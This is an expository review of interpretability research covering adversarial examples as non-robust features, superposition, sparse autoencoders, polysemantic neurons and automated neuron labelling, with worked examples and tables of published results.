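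To define robustness, researchers must choose which changes to an input are permitted, and they usually choose changes too small for people to notice. The definition of robustness therefore depends on human perception, though the definition of usefulness does not. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon".

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

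Their main experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images. They take a photograph of, say, a dog, alter it very slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat, and label it "cat". A person still sees a dog and would call the label wrong. After doing this to the whole training set, they train a new network on the altered images and test it on normal photographs with correct labels.

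They chose the new classes in two ways. In one version, each image got a random class, so the network could not predict the label from what a person sees in the image. In the other, they used a fixed rule, which might relabel all dogs as cats and all cats as ships. The fixed rule makes the test much harder, because a network that learned to label anything that looks like a dog as a cat would do perfectly in training and then get every normal dog wrong.

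| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Restricted ImageNet uses fewer and broader classes than the full ImageNet. Even with the fixed rule, the new network did far better than guessing, which it could only have done by learning from the invisible changes. Those changes would not have helped it recognise unaltered photographs if they had been accidents of the first network.

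Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the images with fixed-rule labels. Adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 most often fooled the kinds that learned most from these images. We should expect this if different networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data.

They also tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training images are altered, within set limits, to cause as much error as possible. For each training photograph, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations in that network's last hidden layer. A new network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images was accurate and fairly hard to fool. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance to attack.

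Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. They also warned that methods that make explanations look more natural, for instance by steering generated images away from noise, hide patterns that the network uses. If they are right, the semantic coherence of such images comes partly from the method.

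The experiment shows that these patterns are sufficient for 43.7% or 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when nothing better is available, but it does not show how much an ordinary network relies on them. If a network relies mostly on visible patterns in ordinary cases, a faithful explanation might still be mostly readable.

### The published discussion

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment, and published the comments as Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, who had both been sceptical, repeated the relabelling experiments and got the same outcome. No attempt at replication failed, but researchers disagreed about what the outcome meant.

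Goh asked whether the invisible changes might also slightly alter the visible features. If "looks like a cat" is measured as a number, an attack aimed at "cat" may raise that number slightly, and with random labels even a slight rise would help predict the label. He found that this effect explains a small part of the result for random labels, but he found no sign of it for the fixed rule, where visible features strongly indicate the wrong class.

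Goh also described two ways a feature could be useful but fragile. It could be a collection of weak signals that add up to a useful one, or a sturdy visible feature contaminated with something useless and easy to alter. The second kind would make the finding less interesting. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and the rest of the original team replied that contamination cannot explain the fixed-rule result. If features were contaminated in this way, an attack would change only the useless part, the sturdy part would stay attached to the wrong label, and the new network would fail on normal photographs.

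Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. Training a new network on them teaches it nothing about real images. These examples are errors in the network, as adversarial examples were earlier assumed to be. Ilyas et al. accepted this and said they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature, only that fixing the errors would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples.

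Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) showed that a new network can also learn from an old network's ordinary mistakes, with no attack involved. The original team gave the example of an old network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass as a frog. A new network trained on such labels will learn that green suggests "frog", which is often correct, so it does fairly well on real photographs. The team took this as support for their view, since the new network still learns useful features from labels that look meaningless. But anybody can see a green background. Success with wrong labels therefore shows that a network has learned a useful pattern, but only the tiny size of the changes in the original experiment shows that people miss the pattern.

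### Grue, lens flare and the plumage of birds

Networks may use predictive patterns that people cannot see. Buckner, who later wrote about bias in comparisons between people and machines, asks whether such patterns belong to the objects or to the way the network processes them.

Prediction alone cannot settle this, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with an invented word. In Buckner's version, something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same perfect record, although they imply different colors for emeralds after t. Almost everyone expects the next emeralds to be green, but the record cannot be the reason, because it supports both claims equally.

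A network's test score doesn't show whether a pattern will hold for photographs from other sources if the test and training photographs come from the same one. The pattern can predict the class in all of them and fail when the source changes. Non-robust features might be like grue in this respect.

The argument is equally a problem for human categories. Goodman looked for a principled reason to prefer "green" and concluded that we are just used to it. Quine answered that evolution shaped our sense of similarity, so the properties that seem natural to us are ones that helped our ancestors survive. That gives us some reason to trust "green", but a much weaker reason to think evolution gave us the right categories for protein folding. Quine expected mature sciences to stop relying on our inborn sense of similarity.

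Buckner proposes that some patterns are artefacts, a third possibility besides real signal and random noise. An artefact is produced by the method but can still be predictive. For example, we can use lens flare in a photograph to locate the light source, but the lens produces the flare's shapes, which look like nothing in the scene. Buckner also describes a migraine symptom, a shimmering blind spot brought on by sunlight flickering through a forest on his cycling route. He experienced it nowhere else during his years in Germany, so it predicted the forest perfectly even though it was not a feature of the forest.

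On the other hand, some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in each other's plumage where people see plain dark feathers. Those contrasts are real and may explain why a mating display works, so a biologist who dismissed them because people can't see them would be making an anthropocentric error. Non-robust features could be like the plumage or like the lens flare, and people's inability to see them doesn't help us decide which.

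Buckner suggests three ways to tell whether a pattern is an artefact. Researchers could trace which design choices in a network produce it, as they did for the checkerboard marks in early computer-generated images. They could check whether several different methods find the same pattern. They could also test whether the pattern supports interventions. One that lets scientists change how a protein folds is unlikely to be an artefact, whereas in Buckner's migraine example, treating the migraine would not change the trees. He adds that what counts as an artefact depends partly on the purpose. For example, the director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares.

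### Do the patterns survive a change of method?

The patterns do well on one version of Buckner's second test, because networks with different designs learn them, but they do worse when the kind of training changes. Ilyas and colleagues had used supervised learning, in which a network learns to output labels that people supply. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept the images and added three training methods that need no labels. In one, the network learns to give similar activations to altered versions of the same image. In another it learns to fill in missing patches, and in the third it learns to remove noise.

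The researchers matched activations to build robust training images from an adversarially trained network and non-robust ones from an ordinary network. They trained new networks on these images and measured how well a simple probe could read the correct class from the networks' activations, compared with networks trained the same way on normal images. On CIFAR-10, the robust images retained 79% of normal performance with the worst of the four training methods, while the non-robust images retained 31%. In the original work, which used only supervised learning, the two had looked almost equally good, at 85% and 82% accuracy. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods.

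Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. This does suggest that the features are closer to artifacts of the training method than to real properties of the things pictured. But the conclusion assumes that a truly useful feature should help with every method, which is questionable. A network that learns to ignore certain alterations will also ignore any real pattern that those alterations destroy. Li and colleagues also extracted the non-robust features from supervised networks, so supervised networks were the most likely to benefit from them. Their results count against the robust features too, which gave little protection from attack under the other training methods.

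*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) looks for the cause of adversarial examples in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has units, along overlapping directions. If this overlap is the main cause, a small change to an image could disturb many stored features at once, and some of the resulting errors would reflect how the network stores features rather than a hidden category in the world. This is the kind of causal history Buckner asked for, but it would still have to account for the relabelling experiment, in which a new network learned something true about ordinary photographs from the disturbances.

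### Stand-ins for concepts that people lack

If some patterns that people cannot see are real, a network could succeed at a scientific task for reasons that no scientist can follow. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes how this might happen. He starts from a modest definition of a concept as a fairly stable representation that its owner can revise and combine with others. For example, a dog may have separate concepts of individuals and roles if it treats one dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and another dog only as a threat.

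Boge hesitates to say that networks have concepts even in this sense, partly because they make odd mistakes. He credits them instead with "functional concept proxies", parts of a network that give it abilities similar to, or better than, those that people get from concepts. These proxies sometimes fail in ways that show they are only stand-ins for concepts. The term avoids both the anthropomorphic error and the anthropocentric one.

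The other half of Boge's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. Machine-learning researchers speak of a Clever Hans problem when a network succeeds through quirks of its training data and then fails on new data. Boge describes the reverse case, in which a network trained on a huge and poorly understood dataset learns patterns that hold for new data but that no person has a concept for.

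Buckner's leading example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. In a 2020 competition, about two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements. A staff member at Foldit, an online protein-folding project, had said that the original AlphaFold improved prediction without directly increasing our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. Buckner speculates that networks may predict folding from "interaction fingerprints" spread across the whole protein, which could resemble the non-robust features of images.

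This is still a possibility, not a finding about AlphaFold2. Accurate predictions on new proteins make a Clever Hans explanation unlikely, but they don't show whether the network uses categories that biologists lack or combines familiar ones in ways too complicated to follow. To find out, someone would have to look inside the network and search for more than familiar concepts.

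## Neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated things, 2020 to 2025

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that 4e:55, a well-known polysemantic neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs.

A unit that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs can be interpreted in at least two ways. The network may have a separate feature for each, much like the human concepts, and these features happen to share a unit. Or the unit may represent one category that includes all three, and people have no word for what its members have in common. Researchers should try to separate the features in the first case, but in the second, splitting the category would replace it with human ones.

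Olah and colleagues reject the idea that this unit responds to a single category. They generated images that maximise its activation and saw cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". The images rule out some simple shared features, such as two shining discs side by side, which would explain a cat's eyes and a car's headlights but not the whiskers or legs. They are weaker evidence against a category that nobody would recognise in a picture, since a person still has to decide what they show.

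Another group of units in InceptionV1 puzzled the researchers at first but turned out to be simple. These units respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected this feature and had to invent a name for it, "high-low frequency detector". Besides looking at the images that activate the units most strongly, they recommend supporting the name with checks such as testing the units on artificial pictures, tracing how earlier units produce the response, and examining how later units use it.

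Tracing connections also gave researchers a reason to think that features share units. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such unit, and the network spreads the car signal over several units that respond mainly to dogs. In this case, the car part of a mixed unit comes from an earlier unit that responds only to cars, so people are not just reading "car" into the mixture.

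### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions, would explain why a single neuron responds to seemingly unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce superposition. They used very small networks and artificial data, so they knew every feature in advance.

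In one experiment, the input is a list of five numbers, one for each feature. Each number is usually 0, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the five numbers into two and then recover the original five:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

x is the list of five features and h is the pair of numbers in the middle. W assigns each feature a direction in two dimensions, and Wᵀ reads a feature back by measuring how far h extends along that direction. The network also learns b, a constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

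When the features are active most of the time, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is 0 in 80% of inputs, it stores four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours.

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they interfere. For neighbours this is cos 72°, or about 0.31, and for features two steps apart it is cos 144°, or about −0.81. The table gives the value the network computes for each feature before adding b and applying ReLU, assuming every direction has length 1 and every active feature has the value 1.

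| Active features | Reading for 1 | for 2 | for 3 | for 4 | for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only one feature is active, the errors are easy to remove. ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros. Setting b to −0.31 would remove the false readings for the neighbours, but it would lower the correct reading to 0.69. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks use a slightly negative b and lengthen the directions to compensate.

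Two active features can cause a worse error. If features 1 and 3 are active together, the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is inactive. No choice of b can fix this, because features 1 and 3 together produce the same h as feature 2 alone with a value of 0.62.

The network can tolerate such mistakes if they are rare. If each feature is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only 2.3% of inputs. If each is active half the time, the figure is 81%. So when features are rare, the network can keep three features that it would otherwise lose, with only occasional mistakes.

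Large networks can also have much less interference than the pentagon. In 1,600 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.025 in size, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The pentagon also shows how a polysemantic neuron could arise. If we treat the two numbers in h as two units and turn the pentagon so that feature 1 lies along the first unit, the second unit has an activation of 0.95 for feature 2 and 0.59 for feature 3. If feature 2 is cat faces and feature 3 is car fronts, a researcher who collects the inputs that activate this unit will find both, even though the network stores them as separate features.

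Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Their experiment also can't show which features a real network has, because they supplied the features themselves. Five properties that nobody has a word for would fit a pentagon equally well. Reading 4e:55 as a shared unit therefore requires claiming both that several features share it and that those features are the ones people would name.

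The same difficulty came up when Elhage and colleagues tried to define a feature. If any function of the input counts, "cat plus car" is as much a feature as "cat", though it seems to them like a mixture. If only properties that people understand count, the definition leaves out any unfamiliar chemical structure that AlphaFold may have discovered. They loosely adopted a third definition, that a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, but it doesn't depend on whether people understand the property.

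### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If superposition is common, researchers should look for the overlapping directions instead of studying single units. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of a layer as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In its basic form, it takes the layer's activations, z, and computes

c = ReLU(Ez + a)

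ẑ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₘdₘ

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each c is the amount of that direction in the sum. There are usually many more directions than there are units in the layer. Training adjusts E, a and the directions to make the following as small as possible, on average over many inputs:

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the c's to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

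Suppose only feature 2 in the pentagon is active, so the two units have activations of 0.31 and 0.95. The autoencoder could rebuild these activations from the directions of the two units, with a penalty of 1.26λ, or from a single direction along feature 2, with a penalty of λ. The lower penalty favours the feature's own direction, even though the autoencoder is not given the features in advance.

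This objective contains no human labels, which is an advantage over probes and checklists. But a low penalty doesn't guarantee that the directions are the network's features. Suppose two features lie at right angles and are often active together, each with a value of 1. The penalty is 2λ if the autoencoder uses a separate direction for each, but only 1.41λ if it uses one direction halfway between them. If the combination is common enough, the autoencoder may give it a direction of its own. The method also assumes that each feature is a single direction, but some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

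Researchers have to use their own judgement to assess the result, because the objective doesn't determine how large λ should be or how many directions to allow, and there is no list of a real network's features to check against. They usually judge a direction by whether the inputs with the highest value of c have related meanings, or get a language model to write a label, which may be unreliable. By this standard, a direction that responds only to cat faces is a success, but if one responds to both cat faces and car fronts, a researcher might allow more directions until it splits. If the network did have a single category that included both, the researcher could break it up and count the result as an improvement.

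Autoencoders also have practical problems. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) note in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that some learned directions are never active, some are duplicates, some features are missing, and the results depend on the random starting point of training. If two autoencoders trained on the same activations find different features, at least some of the differences are artefacts of the method.

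### A neuron as a space of categories

Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) come closer to the single-category reading in *Neuropsychology of AI*, suggesting that even calling a neuron polysemantic may be anthropocentric. Every abstraction groups previously separate things, and in their view we attribute several meanings to a neuron only because we have no category that matches its own.

Pichat and colleagues studied the first two layers (0 and 1) of GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. For each neuron they studied, they took the 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest average activation, ranked them by activation, and compared each token with the next.

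Pichat and colleagues measured how alike two tokens are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the lists of 1,600 numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.38 in layer 0 and 0.42 in layer 1. Neighbouring tokens whose activations matched to two decimal places were no more alike than the rest, at 0.375 and 0.406. The researchers concluded that two tokens can be close in activation without being close in meaning.

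They called these similarities low because they are below 0.5, the midpoint between 0 and 1. It would be better to compare them with the average similarity of randomly chosen tokens, since 0.38 could be high if random pairs average 0.2. Some of their examples also fit the shared-unit reading very well. The tokens for neuron 113 in layer 1 include "alcohol", "nicotine", "whiskey", "cocoa" and "vanilla", but also "Hungary", "Croatia", "Denmark" and "Finland". These look like two familiar categories in one neuron, things people consume for pleasure and European countries.

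Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, then asked whether similarity changes with activation. Among each neuron's top 100 tokens, they compared the 21 neighbouring pairs with the lowest activations with the 21 that had the highest.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, 21 lowest pairs | 0.364 | 0.393 |
| Average similarity, 21 highest pairs | 0.417 | 0.459 |
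| Neurons in which the highest pairs were more alike | 76% | 82% |
| Neurons in which the difference was statistically significant | 30% | 37% |

They attribute very high activations to several of the neuron's inputs pushing in the same direction. For example, suppose a neuron receives 1 from an earlier neuron for drinks, 1 from another for sweet things, and 1 from a third for things served hot. "Cocoa" gets 3, while "beer", "honey" and "soup" get 1 each. Tokens with the highest activations have to meet several conditions, so they tend to be alike, while those with lower activations meet different conditions and may have little in common. This would help explain why labels based on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly often fail for weaker ones.

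Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, developed this into an account of a neuron as a space of sub-categories drawn from neurons in the previous layer. To test it, they found the ten layer 0 neurons with the strongest connections to each layer 1 neuron. The top tokens that each of the ten shares with the layer 1 neuron form a group representing one sub-category. A token's score is its average similarity to the members of a group, averaged over all the groups. The account predicts that tokens with higher activations will have higher scores.

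Only 614 of the 6,400 neurons had enough shared tokens for the main test. In 78% of these, the ten most activating of the 100 tokens had a higher average score than the ten least activating. The difference averaged 0.027 and was statistically significant in 23% of the neurons. The reported correlations of 0.78 to 0.85 between activation rank and score are for an "average neuron" that combines 612 neurons. Averaging removes most of the noise, so these correlations show a consistent trend rather than a strong effect in individual neurons.

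The scoring may itself produce some of this difference. The definition implies that the average for a group includes each member token's similarity with itself, which is always 1. If so, in a group of six where a token's other five similarities are 0.4, its score for that group rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The most activating tokens could then score higher just because they belong to more groups. The ten earlier neurons also supply only part of the input to a neuron in layer 1, which receives information from the token's embedding and from surrounding words.

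Measuring similarity with embeddings partly reintroduces the human standard. The embeddings come from GPT-2 XL, not from human judges, but the model learned them by predicting text that people wrote, and Pichat and colleagues concede that they are closer to human meanings than the neurons' own categories are. Low similarity therefore shows that a neuron's tokens don't belong together by a roughly human standard. We would expect this whether the neuron represents one machine concept or several human-like features.

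An intervention could provide better evidence, but none of the three studies includes one. If a neuron takes a sub-category from a neuron in the layer before, silencing the earlier neuron should lower the later neuron's activation for the tokens in that group and leave the other groups mostly unchanged. Even this would show only where the parts come from, not that they form a single category. Pichat and colleagues present their account as an alternative to superposition that doesn't contradict it, and compare the two with the wave and particle descriptions in physics. Their account is quite close to the idea that several features share a unit, since it places several fairly coherent sub-categories inside each neuron.

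### Words that do not translate

Differences between human languages offer another argument for the single-category reading. Persian has a word, "tarouf", for a form of ritual politeness that takes a longer description in English. A shopkeeper may refuse payment, a guest may decline tea that they want, and two people at a door may each insist that the other go first. An English speaker might call a unit that responds to all three scenes polysemantic, even though a Persian speaker would recognise them as examples of one concept.

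Whether a unit appears to have one meaning or several depends partly on the observer's vocabulary. Suppose a language had one word for gates that people walk through, another for gates that vehicles drive through, and no word that covers both. To its speakers, a unit that responds to every kind of gate would seem to mix two concepts. English can create the same problem when it has no single word for what a unit responds to.

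A similar thing can happen in arithmetic. A network can multiply x and y by using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The product xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A unit that tracks x + y will respond when x is large and also when y is large. A researcher who thinks only in terms of x and y might call it polysemantic, but "x + y" describes it completely. The network has only two quantities to represent and can do so in two dimensions, so there is no superposition. Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is only one possible explanation for them.

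These examples show that lacking a word for a category is poor evidence that the category doesn't exist, but they don't show that every odd mixture is a category. English speakers can learn what "tarouf" means from a few examples and then recognise new ones, and "x + y" gives an exact prediction for any pair of numbers. Nobody has offered a comparable account of what cat faces, car fronts and cat legs have in common. The words in the argument are also all human ones, so it is weaker evidence about categories that people have never needed to name.

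### Different concepts at different activation levels

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides each unit's activations into several ranges and describes each range separately. After inspecting 128 units by hand, the researchers judged that about 85% respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the highest activations.

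Haider and colleagues, who also used interventions, report something similar in language models. They worked with texts that people had already sorted by topic, emotion or sentiment. In one dataset of film reviews, more than 60% of the units most active for one sentiment were also among the most active for the other. But different topics often activated the same unit at different typical levels. One unit in the language model Llama had average activations for stories about computer chips, higher ones for technology stories with a business angle, and lower ones for stories that mixed in sport or world news.

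For each unit and concept, they calculated the average activation, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely activations spread around the average. They then assigned the concept the range

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

If activations follow a bell curve, about 98.8% of them fall within 2.5 standard deviations of the average. Suppose a unit averages 2.0 for science stories and 3.5 for sport, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for both. The ranges are then 1.5 to 2.5 and 3.0 to 4.0, so a researcher can zero the science activations without changing the sport ones. If the average for sport were 2.5, its range would be 2.0 to 3.0, and the two ranges would overlap.

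Haider and colleagues tried to make models fail at recognising one concept while still recognising the others. They zeroed the units most relevant to that concept, either regardless of their activation or only when it fell in the concept's range. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. DBpedia-14 is a collection of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories.

| Model and texts | Target concept, whole unit zeroed | Target concept, range zeroed | Other concepts, whole unit zeroed | Other concepts, range zeroed |
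|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBpedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBpedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Zeroing only the activations within a range damaged the target concept almost as much as zeroing all of them, and it damaged the other concepts less, so the level of activation carries information about the topic. But the concepts in Llama are far from separate, since the others still lost 48 to 66 points. Some of the improvement also comes from the method itself, because the range includes nearly all of the target's activations, while other concepts' activations outside the range are left unchanged.

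Haider and colleagues also tried this on sparse autoencoder features. Zeroing only a range of a feature's activation values again did less damage to other concepts than zeroing the whole feature, which suggests that some of these features also have more than one meaning.

The Pichat group found that sub-categories in GPT-2 XL do not occupy separate ranges of activation, which seems to contradict these results. But they looked only at the first two layers. In a smaller version of GPT-2, Haider and colleagues also found that concepts overlap a great deal in the early layers, and that they begin to separate more clearly around the fifth or sixth.

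The separate activation ranges that different concepts produce in a polysemantic neuron are consistent with two explanations. Several features could share the neuron and tend to activate it at different levels. Or the neuron could measure one quantity that differs from topic to topic, just as a thermometer measures only temperature but gives different ranges of readings for iced water, bathwater and fresh tea. Haider and colleagues used only concepts that people had already labelled, so their method could find where "sport" and "business" fall on a neuron's scale but not what the scale measures.

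### Evidence that would separate the two readings

If a unit has one category, a single rule should predict its activation in new cases. A researcher who knows little physics might study a unit that tracks entropy, roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system could have. The unit's activation rises when a gas gets warmer and when two gases mix, so the researcher would call it polysemantic. The researcher could test this with melting ice. Its temperature stays the same as it melts and no gases mix, so "warming" and "mixing" predict no change, but its entropy rises. If the unit's activation also rises, that is good evidence for one category, and the researcher could collect it before learning the word "entropy".

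For 4e:55, the rule would have to be better than the list of cat faces, car fronts and cat legs at predicting which new images activate the unit. A very flexible rule could fit the known images without identifying a real category, so the rule should be judged by how well it predicts the unit's response to new kinds of image.

Researchers could also test how later layers use 4e:55. If the network stores cats and cars as separate features, later layers need other units to tell which one is responsible when 4e:55 is active. Researchers could scramble the activations of those other units while leaving 4e:55 unchanged. If a later unit that depends on 4e:55 still responds normally, it probably uses the mixed category as it is. If its response breaks down, it was probably combining several units to recover "cat" or "car". Results might differ between later units, since a network could distinguish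 cats from cars and still use a category that covers both.

Under the definition that Elhage and colleagues adopted, one test is to train a larger network and see whether cat faces and car fronts get separate neurons. Separate neurons would support the shared-unit reading, but not conclusively. A larger network might also have separate neurons for garden gates and car-park gates, and this wouldn't make "gate" an accidental mixture in the smaller network.

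Training several networks of the same size from different random starting points might be more informative. If features share units only to save space, another network could easily pair cat faces with something other than cars. If the same three things kept sharing a unit, a common category would become more plausible, but the training images could also explain the result. Superposition causes fewer errors when the overlapping features rarely occur together, and cats and cars seldom appear in the same photograph, so several networks might pair them for that reason alone.

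## Tests of whether a human label says what a unit does, 2021 to 2026

A plausible label can be wrong, because a few inputs with something in common are enough to suggest one. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a neuron whose meaning seemed clear until they changed the dataset. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Its last layer turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

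The sentences that activate neuron 221 most strongly suggest a different plausible label in each of three datasets. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event. In a sample from novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

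To see how common this is, the researchers gave annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether the sentences produced high activations or were chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 82% |
| Random draw | 14% |

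The samples were small, at 25 to 33 sets per row, but random directions did as well as neurons. Szegedy and colleagues had found the same in image networks they studied by eye. Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. As in image networks, the inputs furthest along almost any direction tend to be close to one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so a different group of neighbouring inputs lies furthest along a direction in each dataset. Some patterns may also depend on the annotator, since one found 23 patterns in 40 sets and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

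Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, it rose in all four datasets or fell in all four. If the trends in different datasets were unrelated, the figure would be about 0.06%. The words with the most consistent trends included "can", "is" and "was", which an annotator looking for a topic would probably ignore.

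Neuron 221 might still respond to a single category that covers songs, dated events and things in pockets, but ten sentences that share a theme and come from one dataset are poor evidence for any label.

### Labels written and scored by a language model

A better test uses the label to predict the unit's activations on other text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 do this for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which the Pichat group also studied.

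*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes a test of neuron labels that began by running 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activation for each token, and wrote a short label. GPT-4 then used the label to predict the neuron's activations on text without seeing the real ones. The label's score depends on the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

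Suppose a neuron has the activations in the second column below, and GPT-4 predicts activations from two candidate labels.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "countries" | Predicted from "things French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| wine | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Peru | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.32 for "countries" and 0.95 for "things French", so the predictions could account for 10% and 90% of the variance (the correlation squared). The method penalises a label for missing "wine" as well as for wrongly including "Peru". A person looking only at the strongest examples would not notice either error.

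Most of the real labels scored poorly. OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. The average score was 0.15, a correlation that accounts for about 2% of the variance. Pichat and colleagues note that the average fell in later layers.

A neuron might get a low score because it represents something for which people have no concept, and OpenAI lists this as a possibility. The neuron could also mix several familiar concepts, or GPT-4 could have written a bad label. There is some evidence for bad labels. People wrote better ones than GPT-4, many of GPT-4's were too broad, and scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its labels. But the human labels scored poorly too, so bad labels probably don't explain all of the low scores.

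Asking for a short label can also affect the score. Neuron 113, described in the last section, responded to whiskey, cocoa and vanilla, and also to Hungary and Denmark. "Pleasant things to consume, and European countries" might predict its activations fairly well, while either half alone would do worse. Researchers could try progressively longer labels and score them on new text. If the score keeps rising, the neuron was just hard to describe briefly, but if it stays low at any length, the neuron remains unexplained, at least by that labeller.

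### Scores depend on the test

A label's score also depends on the texts used to test it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), scores fell significantly when the test used only random text instead of a mixture of random text and strongly activating examples. The autoencoder features still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers, so the drop casts more doubt on the size of the scores than on the ranking.

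Random text can also make a test too easy. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A sample of 1,000 random tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. Predictions based on the label "Socrates" would then get a perfect score because the feature never activates, even though the label covers only half of what the feature does.

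Labelling now mostly targets autoencoder features, and many tests check only whether a feature activates on a given text. EleutherAI, a research group that makes open-source labelling tools, marks the activating words for the labeller, as in "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", which might suggest the label "idioms". In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard yes-or-no test five times on a widely used autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2. The score averaged 0.839 and barely changed between runs. A stable score may still measure the wrong thing, and Chanin could not check this one against known features because artificial data with known features contains no language to label.

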